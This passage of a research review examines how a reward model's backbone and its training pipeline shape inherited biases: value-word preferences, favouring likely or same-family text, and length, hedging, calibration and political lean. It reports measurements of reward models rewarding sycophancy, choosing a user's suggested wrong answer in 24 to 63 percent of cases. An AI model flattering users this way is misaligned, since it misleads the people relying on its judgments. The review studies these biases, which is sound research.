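The Qwen reward models favoured communion over agency even more strongly than the Gemma ones. Training on the Skywork pairs did not narrow Qwen's gap and may have widened it. Even with 106,000 pairs, Qwen had not converged with Llama or Gemma.

The Llama, Gemma and Qwen reward models were all trained on the same labels, but only Llama and Gemma converged in how they rank agency against communion. If the labels were enough to determine that ranking, Qwen should have converged too, so the backbone must still affect the ranking in at least one of the three models. The agreement between Llama and Gemma also does not show that they agree with the raters, because no one asked the raters to rank these words. Comparing the two models cannot reveal a bias they share.

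It is also unclear whether Qwen inherited its leaning towards communion words from the language model, because the test of next-token probabilities covered only Llama and Gemma. Qwen may already have favoured these words before preference training, or the preference labels may have pushed it towards them because of how its hidden states represent the answers. A gap that widens during training fits the second explanation better.

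The other exception is the pair of Generalizable Reward Models, or GRMs, which kept what Christian and colleagues call a "striking" gap after more than 630,000 pairs. The method comes from Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. A GRM keeps the language-modelling head beside the new reward head, and both read the same hidden state. The training loss is

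$$\mathcal{L} = (1 - \lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ penalizes the model for giving the chosen response a low probability, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The second term keeps the hidden states useful for generating text. Yang and colleagues added it because earlier theoretical work had shown that training through a randomly initialized head can distort pretrained features and make a model worse on unfamiliar data.

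Their results show why a developer might want to preserve the backbone. They trained reward models on Gemma 2B and measured the percentage of pairs each model ordered correctly in three test sets. The first set comes from the same collection as the training pairs, and the other two have different kinds of prompts and responses.

| Training pairs | Method | Unified Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
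|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary training | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Ordinary training | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

When the backbone was frozen, so that the labels could only reweight its features, training on ten times as many pairs did not improve accuracy on the training distribution. Letting the backbone change raised accuracy, and adding the text loss, which limits how much the backbone changes, raised it by a further six to eight points on HHH-Alignment. If the text loss also preserves value biases, it makes a reward model more accurate on unfamiliar text but harder to correct.

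Whether the text loss preserves the inherited bias is an open question. Christian and colleagues offer it as a conceivable explanation and ask for targeted experiments. The text loss rewards generating the chosen responses from the preference data, so it allows the hidden states to shift away from their original values toward that data. The GRMs also went through a final stage of ordinary Bradley-Terry training on the Skywork pairs, with no text loss. Without a reward model trained on 630,000 pairs with the ordinary loss for comparison, the GRM result could mean that the text loss preserves the bias, or that the gap persists regardless and its narrowing at 106,000 pairs was partly chance.

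### Is the bias "durable"?

In their abstract, Christian and colleagues call the effect "surprisingly durable", which is fair for the amount of data in common use. The Skywork set, on which several leading reward models trained, falls below their threshold, and training on it left a clear gap in their own runs. They also conclude, more strongly, that these biases "cannot be readily overcome via preference modeling". Their largest runs on Llama and Gemma are hard to reconcile with this claim, since they used only 106,000 pairs, an eighth of the public Unified Feedback collection, and developers have trained reward models on several hundred thousand. The stronger claim depends on Qwen, a single backbone in an exploratory analysis, and on the GRMs, which have no control. Training on all 850,000 pairs of Unified Feedback with the ordinary loss would test it directly.

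The low-rank adapter may also have made the bias look more durable than it is. Full training can change the backbone in every direction, so it might close the gap with fewer preference pairs. Released reward models trained with other recipes still differ by backbone family, so the adapter can't be the whole cause, but those models are not matched on data. The effect of backbone size is harder to judge because the controlled runs used only backbones of 2 and 3 billion parameters. A larger backbone might have stronger biases, or it might represent the distinctions in the labels more clearly and so learn them from fewer pairs.

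### Evidence from language models

Several groups have asked the same question about language models themselves, with larger models and different measures of value. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, studied how models balance honesty against kindness. (An earlier version had the title *Inside you are many wolves*.) They described situations in which, for example, someone who knows a lot about baking privately rates a friend's cake at one star out of five. The model then chose what this person would say from eight options, four descriptive words and their negations, such as "not amazing". The researchers fitted the choices with a formula that psychologists had developed for polite speech:

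$$P(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(a\,[\,\omega_{\text{inf}} U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}} U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}} U_{\text{pre}}\,]\big)$$

Here $s$ is the true rating and $u$ is the remark. $U_{\text{inf}}$ measures how well the remark conveys the rating, $U_{\text{soc}}$ how good it makes the listener feel, and $U_{\text{pre}}$ how well it shows the balance between the two that the speaker wants to project. The researchers tracked the weights $\omega$, and $a$ sets how consistently the speaker picks the best remark.

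Researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which puts more emphasis on harmlessness. They trained each model on each dataset with two methods, for eight runs in total. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs through its implicit reward, while PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that needs a separate reward model. The weights the models placed on information, kindness and self-presentation changed most in the first quarter of training. Qwen kept a higher weight on information and a lower one on self-presentation than Llama under every combination of dataset and method. As expected, UltraFeedback raised the weight on information and HH-RLHF raised the weight on kindness, but the two backbones did not converge.

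Both this study and the reward-model runs find early movement, then a plateau with a gap remaining. But policy training usually includes something that helps preserve the gap. DPO and PPO both hold the policy near its starting point, through the frozen reference model or the drift penalty, so a policy will keep some of its backbone's values by design. Ordinary reward-model training has no such term, so if the gap persists there, the cause must be the labels, the low learning rate or the backbone's features.

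Under PPO, the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project ended at about 0.7 in all four runs, on a scale where 1 is entirely informative. Under DPO, Qwen went almost to 1 and Llama stayed lower. All the PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, whose backbone is Llama 3, so the shared reward may have drawn the policies together on this parameter. That would be a small sign that a reward model's values can carry over to policies with other backbones. However, Murthy and colleagues did not vary the reward model, and they trained for only one pass.

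Researchers have also measured the values of Olmo 3 7B, whose developers publish every stage of its training, by having it answer tens of thousands of queries that each force a choice between two values. Its ranking of 265 values changed most during instruction tuning and DPO and least during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. DPO made the model less cautious. When the researchers ran DPO on 16,000 of the same pairs with the labels reversed, so that they favored the model's existing caution, its values changed more than with the original labels. Reward models might behave similarly, so that removing a bias would take more pairs than reinforcing it. But the experiment covered only one model family, so it doesn't measure how much of a difference between backbones survives training.

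Another Olmo result does not carry over to reward models. DPO on pairs whose chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones still made the model less safe, apparently because even the chosen responses were less safe than the model's own answers. A reward model trained on the same pairs learns that each chosen response is better than the rejected one, not how to produce it, so it should rank the safer response higher.

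*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) is the closest match to the design of Christian and colleagues. It crossed two backbones, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, with two sets of instruction data, Flan and Tulu 2, and ran each combination with three seeds. The researchers scored every model on 32 cognitive biases, such as the framing effect, where a treatment with a "90% survival rate" seems better than one with a "10% mortality rate". Each score compares the model's answers to a neutral prompt and to one with the biasing element, on a scale from −1 to 1. Each model's 32 scores form a vector that serves as its bias profile, and the researchers measured the distances between these vectors.

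Models with the same backbone were 1.18 apart on average, and models with different backbones were 1.33 apart. Grouping the models by instruction data barely separated them, with average distances of 1.24 within groups and 1.28 between groups. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how cleanly a grouping separates the models, was 0.10 for the backbone and 0.03 for the instruction data. The backbone explains more of the variation than the data does, but neither explains most of it. Itzhak and colleagues describe pretraining as the main cause of the biases, which is a strong claim given how weakly the models cluster. Their comparison also doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from other differences between OLMo and T5, including architecture and size.

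Their study does help assess two weaknesses of the reward-model runs, the single run per condition and the use of low-rank adapters. The scores for some biases varied a lot with the seed, from near zero in one run to much higher in another, so a single run per condition is a real limitation when measuring bias. Averaged over seeds, the study's scores correlated at 0.49 (OLMo) and 0.59 (T5) with those of the original models, which other developers had trained on the same kind of data without adapters. The researchers also used LoRA, at ranks of 64 to 512. To check that the adapters had not caused the biases to persist, they analysed released versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that developers had trained in full on Tulu 2 or ShareGPT, a set of chatbot conversations. These models also grouped by backbone, which is some reassurance about the rank-32 reward-model runs, though instruction tuning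 has a different loss and the study's LoRA ranks were higher.

Pretrained models can carry a bias that becomes visible only after instruction tuning. On questions that test whether a believable conclusion makes an argument seem valid, T5 scored −0.03 before instruction tuning and 0.50 afterwards, while OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32. Most of the models kept their backbone's direction when the researchers swapped the instruction data. A developer who tested these backbones before training would have found almost no bias of this kind. The agency and communion difference was measurable in the pretrained Llama and Gemma, but other inherited biases may become visible only once the reward model has trained on its labels.

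## Whether reward models favour text their backbone finds likely

If some of a backbone's preference for typical text survives preference training, the reward model will score a response higher simply because the backbone was likely to generate it. This bias would be broader than a preference for agency or communion words, because every response has a likelihood under the backbone.

A correlation between reward and likelihood doesn't prove that the backbone biases the reward model. Good answers are usually fluent, and fluent text is likely under any competent language model, so even a perfect reward model would show some correlation. The labels may also have favoured text from particular language models, which would teach the reward model to score their style highly. The correlation may also reflect a real bias, in which the backbone's own probabilities still influence the score.

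If response quality causes the correlation between reward and the backbone's probabilities, the correlation should vanish among equally good responses. If the labels cause it, reward models trained on the same pairs should favour the same text whatever their backbone. If the backbone's probabilities cause it, the favoured text should change with the backbone.

The reward head usually takes only the final hidden state as input, but likelihood depends on every token. For the head to respond to likelihood, the backbone would have to encode in that state how predictable the text has been. A rough measure would be enough, such as a direction in the hidden state that separates typical text from odd text.

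### Frequent words

Christian and colleagues' 2025 token search covered ten reward models, and one of its main findings was that reward models overvalue more frequent tokens. Frequency is a crude measure of likelihood because it reflects how common a token is in text overall, not how probable it is after a given question.

Reward models do more than copy next-token probabilities. The researchers found that the probabilities of fine-tuned language models overweighted common words such as "The" and "A", while the reward models' top answers were words such as "love". GRM-Gemma2-2B gives the rare word "felicity" a score of 4.47, above lowercase "love" at 4.34. The preference for frequent tokens is therefore a tendency across the vocabulary, with exceptions among the highest-scoring tokens.

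Three explanations could account for reward models scoring common words higher. Good answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, such as "love" and "life", are common words. Common words also appear far more often in preference pairs, so the labels affect their scores more directly. Finally, the backbone has seen rare tokens only occasionally, so it may represent them poorly. Developers pretrain on similar web text, so a frequency bias from the backbone would look much the same in Llama and Gemma reward models.

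### Likelihood under ten language models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured whether rewards rise with the likelihood of a response under particular language models. Their measure removes the part of likelihood that all the models share. For a language model $m$, a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, they compute

$$s_m(y \mid x) = \frac{\log P_m(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}, \qquad \Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p(y \mid x)$$

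where $p$ runs over the other models in a panel of ten. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes models with different tokenizers comparable. If a 100-byte response has a log-likelihood of −40 under Qwen and the median for the other nine models is −50, then $\Delta s$ for Qwen is 0.10. Text that every model finds predictable gets a value near zero, so the measure picks out text that suits one model more than the rest.

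The researchers used 2,400 prompts from real conversations with chatbots, each with a chosen and a rejected response. The 4,800 responses came from 24 language models. The researchers computed the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, between $\Delta s$ and the scores of five reward models.

Three of these are from Skywork's second generation of reward models and share a training pipeline, but have different backbones (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B). The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built the fourth on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The fifth, from OpenAssistant, uses DeBERTa, an older language model that processes text but does not generate it. In the table, each row is a language model from the panel and each column is a reward model.

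| Language model | Skywork, Llama 8B | Skywork, Qwen 8B | Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | Ai2, Llama 8B | OpenAssistant, DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
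| Gemma 2 9B | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.12 | −0.23 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.20 | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.18 | −0.09 | −0.08 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Average size, ignoring sign | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The average correlation, ignoring sign, is about 0.1 for every reward model, which corresponds to roughly 1 percent of the variance in reward ranks. The largest single correlation, 0.37, corresponds to about 14 percent. Fein and colleagues still found significant correlations when they used Pearson's coefficient, normalized by tokens or characters, or left Qwen2.5 7B out of the panel.

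All five reward models correlate most with Qwen2.5 7B, though none is built on it. If the backbone's own probabilities caused these correlations, each reward model should correlate most with its own backbone. Skywork's Qwen 8B reward model correlates at only 0.06 with its own backbone but at 0.17 with Llama 3.1 8B, almost the same as the 0.19 for Skywork's Llama reward model. The smallest Qwen reward model correlates slightly negatively with its own backbone.

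Across the ten rows, the figures for Skywork's Llama and Qwen 8B reward models, which share a training pipeline but not a backbone, have a Pearson correlation of 0.92. The figures for the Skywork and Ai2 reward models on Llama 3.1 8B, which share a backbone but not a pipeline, correlate at 0.54. Without the Qwen2.5 7B row, which is high in every column, the correlations are 0.87 for the shared pipeline and 0.19 for the shared backbone. These estimates are rough because they come from ten rows and a handful of reward models, but they suggest that training data matters more than the backbone for this kind of style preference. Fein and colleagues favour a similar explanation, that reward models learn the styles of the language models that wrote or labelled their preference data.

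Training data is a less convincing explanation for Qwen2.5 7B coming first everywhere. OpenAssistant released its DeBERTa reward model in 2023, and Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in 2024, so the reward model's preference pairs can't have included text from Qwen2.5. The correlation of 0.18 must have another cause. Qwen2.5 may have learned a style that earlier chatbots already used and that the older labels favoured. Long or heavily formatted answers may also be more predictable to Qwen2.5 than to the other models, and the DeBERTa reward model strongly favours length.

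Answer quality could also contribute. Subtracting the panel median removes general fluency, but a strong language model may assign higher probability to correct answers than weak models do. That would fit the results for Qwen2.5 7B, whose correlations are all positive, and Qwen2.5 0.5B, whose correlations are all negative. It does not explain why the newer Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B have much weaker correlations.

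Pooling prompts is another complication, because a reward model's scores for different prompts aren't comparable. Suppose a reward model gives high scores to all answers to programming questions, and Qwen2.5 assigns code a higher probability than the other models do. Reward and $\Delta s$ would then correlate across prompts even if the reward model never preferred the more Qwen-like of two answers to the same question. A policy couldn't exploit that correlation, because it controls its answers but not its prompts. Correlating reward with $\Delta s$ separately for each prompt, over many answers, would show whether the reward model prefers Qwen-like answers.

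### Responses from the same model family

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found evidence that points more towards the backbone. Their test used the responses that language models write instead of the probabilities they assign. They had eight language models respond to 977 prompts, and many reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen ranked the eight responses to each prompt. They compared how highly the reward models built on each backbone ranked each language model's responses.

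Malik and colleagues found that reward models ranked responses from their own backbone, or its family, higher than reward models with other backbones did. They call the effect slight but statistically significant, and show its size only in charts. All the reward models ranked the same responses, so differences in response quality can't explain it. The effect also held when the researchers separated reward models trained on Tulu's preference data from those trained on Skywork's, so differences in training data can't fully explain it either. Still, reward models trained on the Tulu data, which includes responses written by a Tulu model, favoured Tulu's responses more.

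The Tulu and Llama reward models share a pretrained model, since Tulu 3 8B started from pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. Any difference between the two groups must therefore come from instruction tuning or later stages. These stages also affect benchmark scores. With the same combined preference data, the best reward model built on pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9, compared with 68.2 with the instruction-tuned Tulu model and 72.8 with Meta's instruction-tuned version.

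The experiment does not show that likelihood causes this bias. A reward model built on Qwen might rank Qwen's answers highly because the two models share knowledge and mistakes. Knowledge does carry over from the backbone. The reward model on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct chose the right answer to 71.6 percent of the benchmark's mathematics questions. The one on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 61.7 percent, and even the one on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored only 69.9 percent. Shared mistakes would bias the reward model towards its family's own errors, which is also an inherited bias but differs from a preference for predictable text.

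Fein and colleagues' table allows a similar comparison, because each row shows how the scores of five reward models correlate with the style of one language model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation averages 0.15 for the two reward models built on it and 0.09 for the other three, a small difference in the expected direction. The reward model built on Qwen3 8B has a lower correlation with that model's style than three of the other four do, and the one built on Qwen3 0.6B has the lowest correlation in its row. If a reward model does favour its own family's text, relative likelihood seems to capture that preference poorly.

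### Pairing a reward model with a policy

A preference for the family's own text could matter most when the policy comes from that family. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same starting policy, instruction-tuned Tulu 3 8B, with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 over nine standard tests. The table shows results for 14 of the reward models. The best-of-16 scores use responses from the starting policy.

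| Backbone of the reward model | Preference data | Reward models | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu, or Tulu and Skywork | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu, or Tulu and Skywork | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The Llama reward models were the most accurate on the benchmark and the best at choosing among 16 responses, but they improved the policy by at most 2.3 points. Reward models from the policy's own family improved it by 5.4 to 6.6 points with the same kinds of preference data. Another reward model, which the researchers deliberately made bad by training it on reversed labels, matched the best Llama result of 56.4.

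Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should build the reward model on a model from the policy's family. The problem arises only during reinforcement learning, not in best-of-16 sampling, where the Llama reward models were also choosing among Tulu responses. It is therefore unlikely that they simply judge Tulu's text badly. Perhaps a policy drifts towards unfamiliar text as it trains, and a reward model from another family makes worse errors on that text.

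The gap could also come from the scale of the scores. Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, whereas reinforcement learning weighs their size against the drift penalty. If the Llama reward models spread their scores over a wider or narrower range, the same penalty would have a different effect. Malik and colleagues repeated the Llama runs with a penalty weight of 0.0325 instead of 0.05 and still found a gap, but the scales could differ by far more than that. They also tested only reward models with the policy's tokenizer, which excluded Qwen and Gemma. The result therefore rests on one policy and three reward models from another family, two of which differ only slightly.

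Fein and colleagues warn that a reward model that favours the style of the backbone it shares with a policy may inflate that policy's rewards, regardless of answer quality. Malik's tests measure accuracy and instruction following, so they would mostly not detect a policy's answers becoming more uniform. Both could be right, because matching the backbones might improve a policy's test scores while reinforcing its existing habits.

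### Language models as judges

The evidence that evaluators favour likely text is stronger for language models that judge responses without reward training. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) reported that language models can recognize their own writing and prefer it. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed a simpler cause for this preference. They suggested that models favour any text that is predictable to them, which includes their own.

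They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two language models. Eight language models judged the same pairs, with the answers in both orders. For each judge, the researchers looked at pairs that included the judge's own answer and computed

$$\text{Bias} = P(\text{judge picks own} \mid \text{human picks own}) - P(\text{judge picks other} \mid \text{human picks other})$$

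GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5 percent of the time when they preferred its own answer, and 42.5 percent of the time when they preferred the other answer. Its bias score, the difference between these rates, is 0.520, the highest of the eight models. Three of the open models had negative scores.

A judge can get a high bias score without being biased. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, so some of their votes for the other answer were probably mistakes. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 95 percent of pairs and people vote wrongly 10 percent of the time. People then prefer the other answer in 14 percent of pairs, but GPT-4's answer is better in two thirds of those. A perfect judge would agree with people in 99 percent of the pairs where they chose GPT-4 and in 32 percent of the others, which gives a bias score of 0.67.

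The perplexity test avoids much of this problem because it doesn't depend on who wrote the answer. Wataoka and colleagues computed the perplexity of both answers under six open judges, grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity, and compared how often the judge and the human voters chose the first answer. Four judges (two sizes of Vicuna, Koala and an OpenAssistant model) had a clearly stronger preference for low perplexity than people did. When the difference in perplexity was the same, most judges chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which had written none of the answers, also responded to perplexity more strongly than people did.

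Comparing judges with human voters controls for quality, as far as people recognize it. These judges also had no preference labels for the task, so any remaining link between likelihood and preference comes from their earlier training. But the test grouped the pairs by perplexity alone. Long answers often have lower perplexity per token, and language models tend to favour long answers, so some of the effect may be a preference for length. A judge might also give high probability to answers it would rate as correct, and prefer them because they seem correct.

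In 2024, Ohi and colleagues found a similar likelihood bias in language models that graded grammar corrections and descriptions of data. Later work has focused on separating self-preference from quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared judges with three stronger language models as a reference, and concluded that both the style of the answers and the judge's post-training data influence self-preference. The effect of post-training data is consistent with the lineage results for reward models, where the Tulu and Llama groups differ although they share a pretrained model.

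Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 language models as judges, using only pairs of equally good answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each answer out of 10, and a pair counted as equal if the average scores differed by at most 0.25. To remove the effects of answer position and general style, the researchers subtracted a baseline for each judge that excluded the judge's own answers. More capable judges were not less biased, and some of the strongest had a marked preference for their own answers.

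The threshold for equal quality is finer than the scores can support, because the two scoring models' scores for the same answer differed by a median of 0.38. Three human experts agreed with the automatic labels in 79.8 percent of deliberately difficult cases. A strong judge may therefore be detecting real differences within some "equal" pairs.

GPT-4o judged the 270,000 pairs in the Tulu preference data. If it favours text it finds predictable, every reward model trained on those pairs can learn that preference, whatever its backbone. This would produce a pattern shared across backbones, like the one in Fein and colleagues' figures.

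### Counting the backbone's preferences twice

Even a modest reward for likely text could have a large effect on a policy, because reinforcement learning already favours text that its starting model finds likely. The drift penalty makes the best policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\exp(\beta r(x,y))$. Suppose the reward model and policy share a backbone, and the reward contains some multiple $\alpha$ of that model's log-likelihood:

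$$r(x,y) = r_0(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $r_0$ is the rest of the reward. Substituting this into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r_0(x,y)}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha\beta} = \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{1+\alpha\beta}\, e^{\beta r_0(x,y)}$$

The starting model's probabilities now count twice, through the penalty and through the reward. Suppose the starting model gives two equally good answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and $\alpha\beta = 1$. Squaring these and rescaling them to sum to one gives 0.69 and 0.31. A starting split of 0.9 and 0.1 becomes 0.99 and 0.01. The policy loses variety even though no rater preferred the more common answer.

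When the policy and the reward model have different backbones, the extra factor is the probability under the reward model's backbone. If that backbone gives the same two answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, the policy's probabilities change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.39 and 0.61. The policy moves towards text that is likely under both models, so the second backbone adds its own bias but doesn't sharpen that of the first.

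The size of the effect depends on whether the reward follows total log-likelihood or the average per token. For responses of $T$ tokens, a reward of $\alpha$ times the average changes the exponent to $1 + \alpha\beta/T$. With $T = 100$ and $\alpha\beta = 1$, the exponent is only 1.01, so the double count hardly matters. A small influence of total likelihood would therefore change a policy much more than an equally small influence of perplexity.

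Neither Fein nor Malik measured $\alpha$, and it can't be calculated from a correlation without the spread of the scores and of the log-likelihoods. Subtracting the panel median also removes the likelihood that all ten models share, even though that part would be counted twice just like the rest. Estimating $\alpha$ would require regressing the reward on the backbone's log-likelihood across many responses to the same prompt, with quality held fixed.

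The double count adds to a distortion that Xiao and colleagues (2024) called preference collapse. They showed that the drift penalty can nearly eliminate minority preferences from a policy's outputs even when the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly. Suppose 70 percent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the starting policy gives A a probability of 0.6. The trained policy gives A a probability of 0.78 with $\beta = 1$ and about 0.99 with $\beta = 5$. If the reward also contains the starting model's log-likelihood with $\alpha = 1$, A's probability at $\beta = 1$ rises from 0.78 to 0.84.

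Xiao and colleagues proposed replacing the drift penalty with a term that rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many answers. With a suitable weight, the best policy is proportional to $e^{r}$ and gives A a probability of exactly 0.70. But this correction works only if the reward contains nothing but the raters' preferences. If it also contains the starting model's log-likelihood with $\alpha = 1$, the best policy gives A a probability of 0.78, the same as under the drift penalty with an unbiased reward.

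## How length, hedging, sycophancy and political biases vary with the backbone

Users are especially likely to notice answers that are too long, sound too certain, agree with whatever the user said or lean to one political side. Fein and colleagues measured several of these biases on the same five reward models that they tested for likelihood. These models allow some comparison of the effects of backbone and pipeline. Skywork trained its Llama 8B and Qwen 8B models with the same pipeline, and Ai2's Llama model has the same backbone as Skywork's but a different pipeline.

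If Ai2 and Skywork started from different versions of Llama, some of the apparent effect of the pipeline comes from the starting weights. Ai2 used the instruction-tuned release. Fein and colleagues do not name Skywork's starting version, though Skywork's first generation of reward models also used the instruction-tuned release.

### Two backbones and two pipelines

To test for sycophancy, the researchers used multiple-choice questions from four sets covering school mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. For each reward model, they kept the questions on which it scored the correct answer highest. They then added a wrong answer to the user's message ("I think the answer is ...") and counted how often the reward model now scored that answer highest.

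In the length test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote correct and incorrect solutions to school math problems, averaging about 170 to 185 words, and then lengthened the correct ones to an average of 477 words. A reward model that ignores length would choose the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often with the short and long versions of the correct solution.

To test hedging, the researchers compared "The answer is ..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ...". They measured the penalty as the drop in accuracy when only the correct answer is hedged. They also compared hedged and plain versions of the same wrong answer, where the hedged version is better because it is less misleading. They then added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated model should favor higher confidence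 on the questions it gets right.

| Measure | Skywork, Llama 8B | Skywork, Qwen 8B | Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | Ai2, Llama 8B | OpenAssistant, DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to the user's wrong answer (%) | 31 | 24 | 43 | 58 | 63 |
| Change in accuracy when the correct answer is verbose (points) | −7.5 | −13.9 | −11.8 | −25.0 | +34.2 |
| Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges (points) | 27 | 23 | 31 | 23 | 9 |
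| Prefers the hedged version of a wrong answer (%, average of four sets) | 5 | 13 | 5 | 26 | 34 |
| Correlation of confidence label with correctness | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

Changing the backbone from Llama to Qwen moved the sycophancy rate by 7 points, and changing the pipeline moved it by 27. For length, the changes were 6 and 17 points. The penalty for hedging moved by about the same amount in both cases, 4 points for the backbone and 4.5 for the pipeline. This similarity may not hold for hedging in general, because on the other hedging measure, the choice between two wrong answers, the backbone moved the result by 7 points and the pipeline by 21.

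Calibration varied more with the backbone than with the pipeline. The correlation fell by 0.17 when the backbone changed and by 0.08 when the pipeline changed, and the two Llama models had the highest values of the five. Order effects in mathematics followed a similar pattern when the prompt listed the possible answers in a sentence. Moving the correct answer from first to last place changed accuracy by 24 points for Skywork's Llama model and 18 for Ai2's Llama model, but by only 7.5 for Skywork's Qwen 8B model. With lettered options, however, the two Llama models differed from each other more than the two Skywork models did on all four question sets.

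Preference pairs rarely favor an answer for stating the right level of confidence, so training may leave the backbone's calibration mostly unchanged. But length and agreement with the user vary in almost every preference dataset, and developers now select data with length bias and sycophancy in mind. Fein and colleagues suggest that the newer models penalize verbose mathematics because their developers overcorrected for length.

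### How far the comparison can be trusted

The backbone's effect on sycophancy varied by question set. On mathematics, Skywork's Llama model switched to the user's wrong answer 51 percent of the time and the Qwen 8B model 25 percent, a difference as large as the one between pipelines. On general knowledge the rates were 24 and 22 percent, and on the other two sets the Llama model switched less often than the Qwen model. Nearly all of the 7-point overall difference between backbones therefore comes from mathematics. Ai2's model switched more often than Skywork's Llama model on all four sets, by 15 to 26 points.

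Ai2's model also follows users when they are right. On questions that the reward models got wrong without a suggestion, a correct suggestion from the user switched Ai2's model to the right answer 70 to 96 percent of the time, compared with 27 to 50 percent for Skywork's Llama model. Ai2's pipeline seems to have trained the model to weight the user's opinion heavily.

The length result is complicated by the fact that Llama wrote all the solutions, so the two Llama reward models were judging text from their own family and the Qwen models were not. Another test partly avoids this problem by using open-ended prompts with 64 answers each, written by a much smaller Llama model. Within each prompt, the correlation between reward and length was 0.13 for Skywork's Llama model, 0.07 for its Qwen 8B model and −0.06 for Ai2's model. The pipeline again made a larger difference than the backbone. The direction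 of the length bias depends on the task, as the Skywork models slightly favour longer answers here but penalize them in mathematics.

Each cell contains only one reward model. Fein and colleagues give narrow confidence intervals, less than one point either way for sycophancy, but these reflect only the choice of test questions, not how much the result would change if Skywork trained the same model again with another random seed. Eisenstein and colleagues found that changing the seed alone makes reward models choose different answers, so a backbone difference of 4 to 7 points could be chance, though a difference of 17 or 27 points is less likely to be.

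The design also lacks the fourth combination, a Qwen model trained with Ai2's pipeline. Without it, the comparison can't show whether Ai2's data would make any backbone defer to users or only Llama. Malik and colleagues at Ai2 built reward models on Qwen2.5, an older version, and running the same tests on those would nearly fill the gap. Size also matters. The Qwen reward model with 0.6 billion parameters switched to the user's wrong answer 19 points more often than the one with 8 billion, which is a larger difference than the one between Llama and Qwen at equal size.

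### Political lean

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) reported early evidence of political bias in reward models in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic, and asked it to keep style and length similar. Three open reward models, including OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model, gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The larger models favored them more strongly, but size may not be the cause, because the three models also differ in backbone, preference data and training method.

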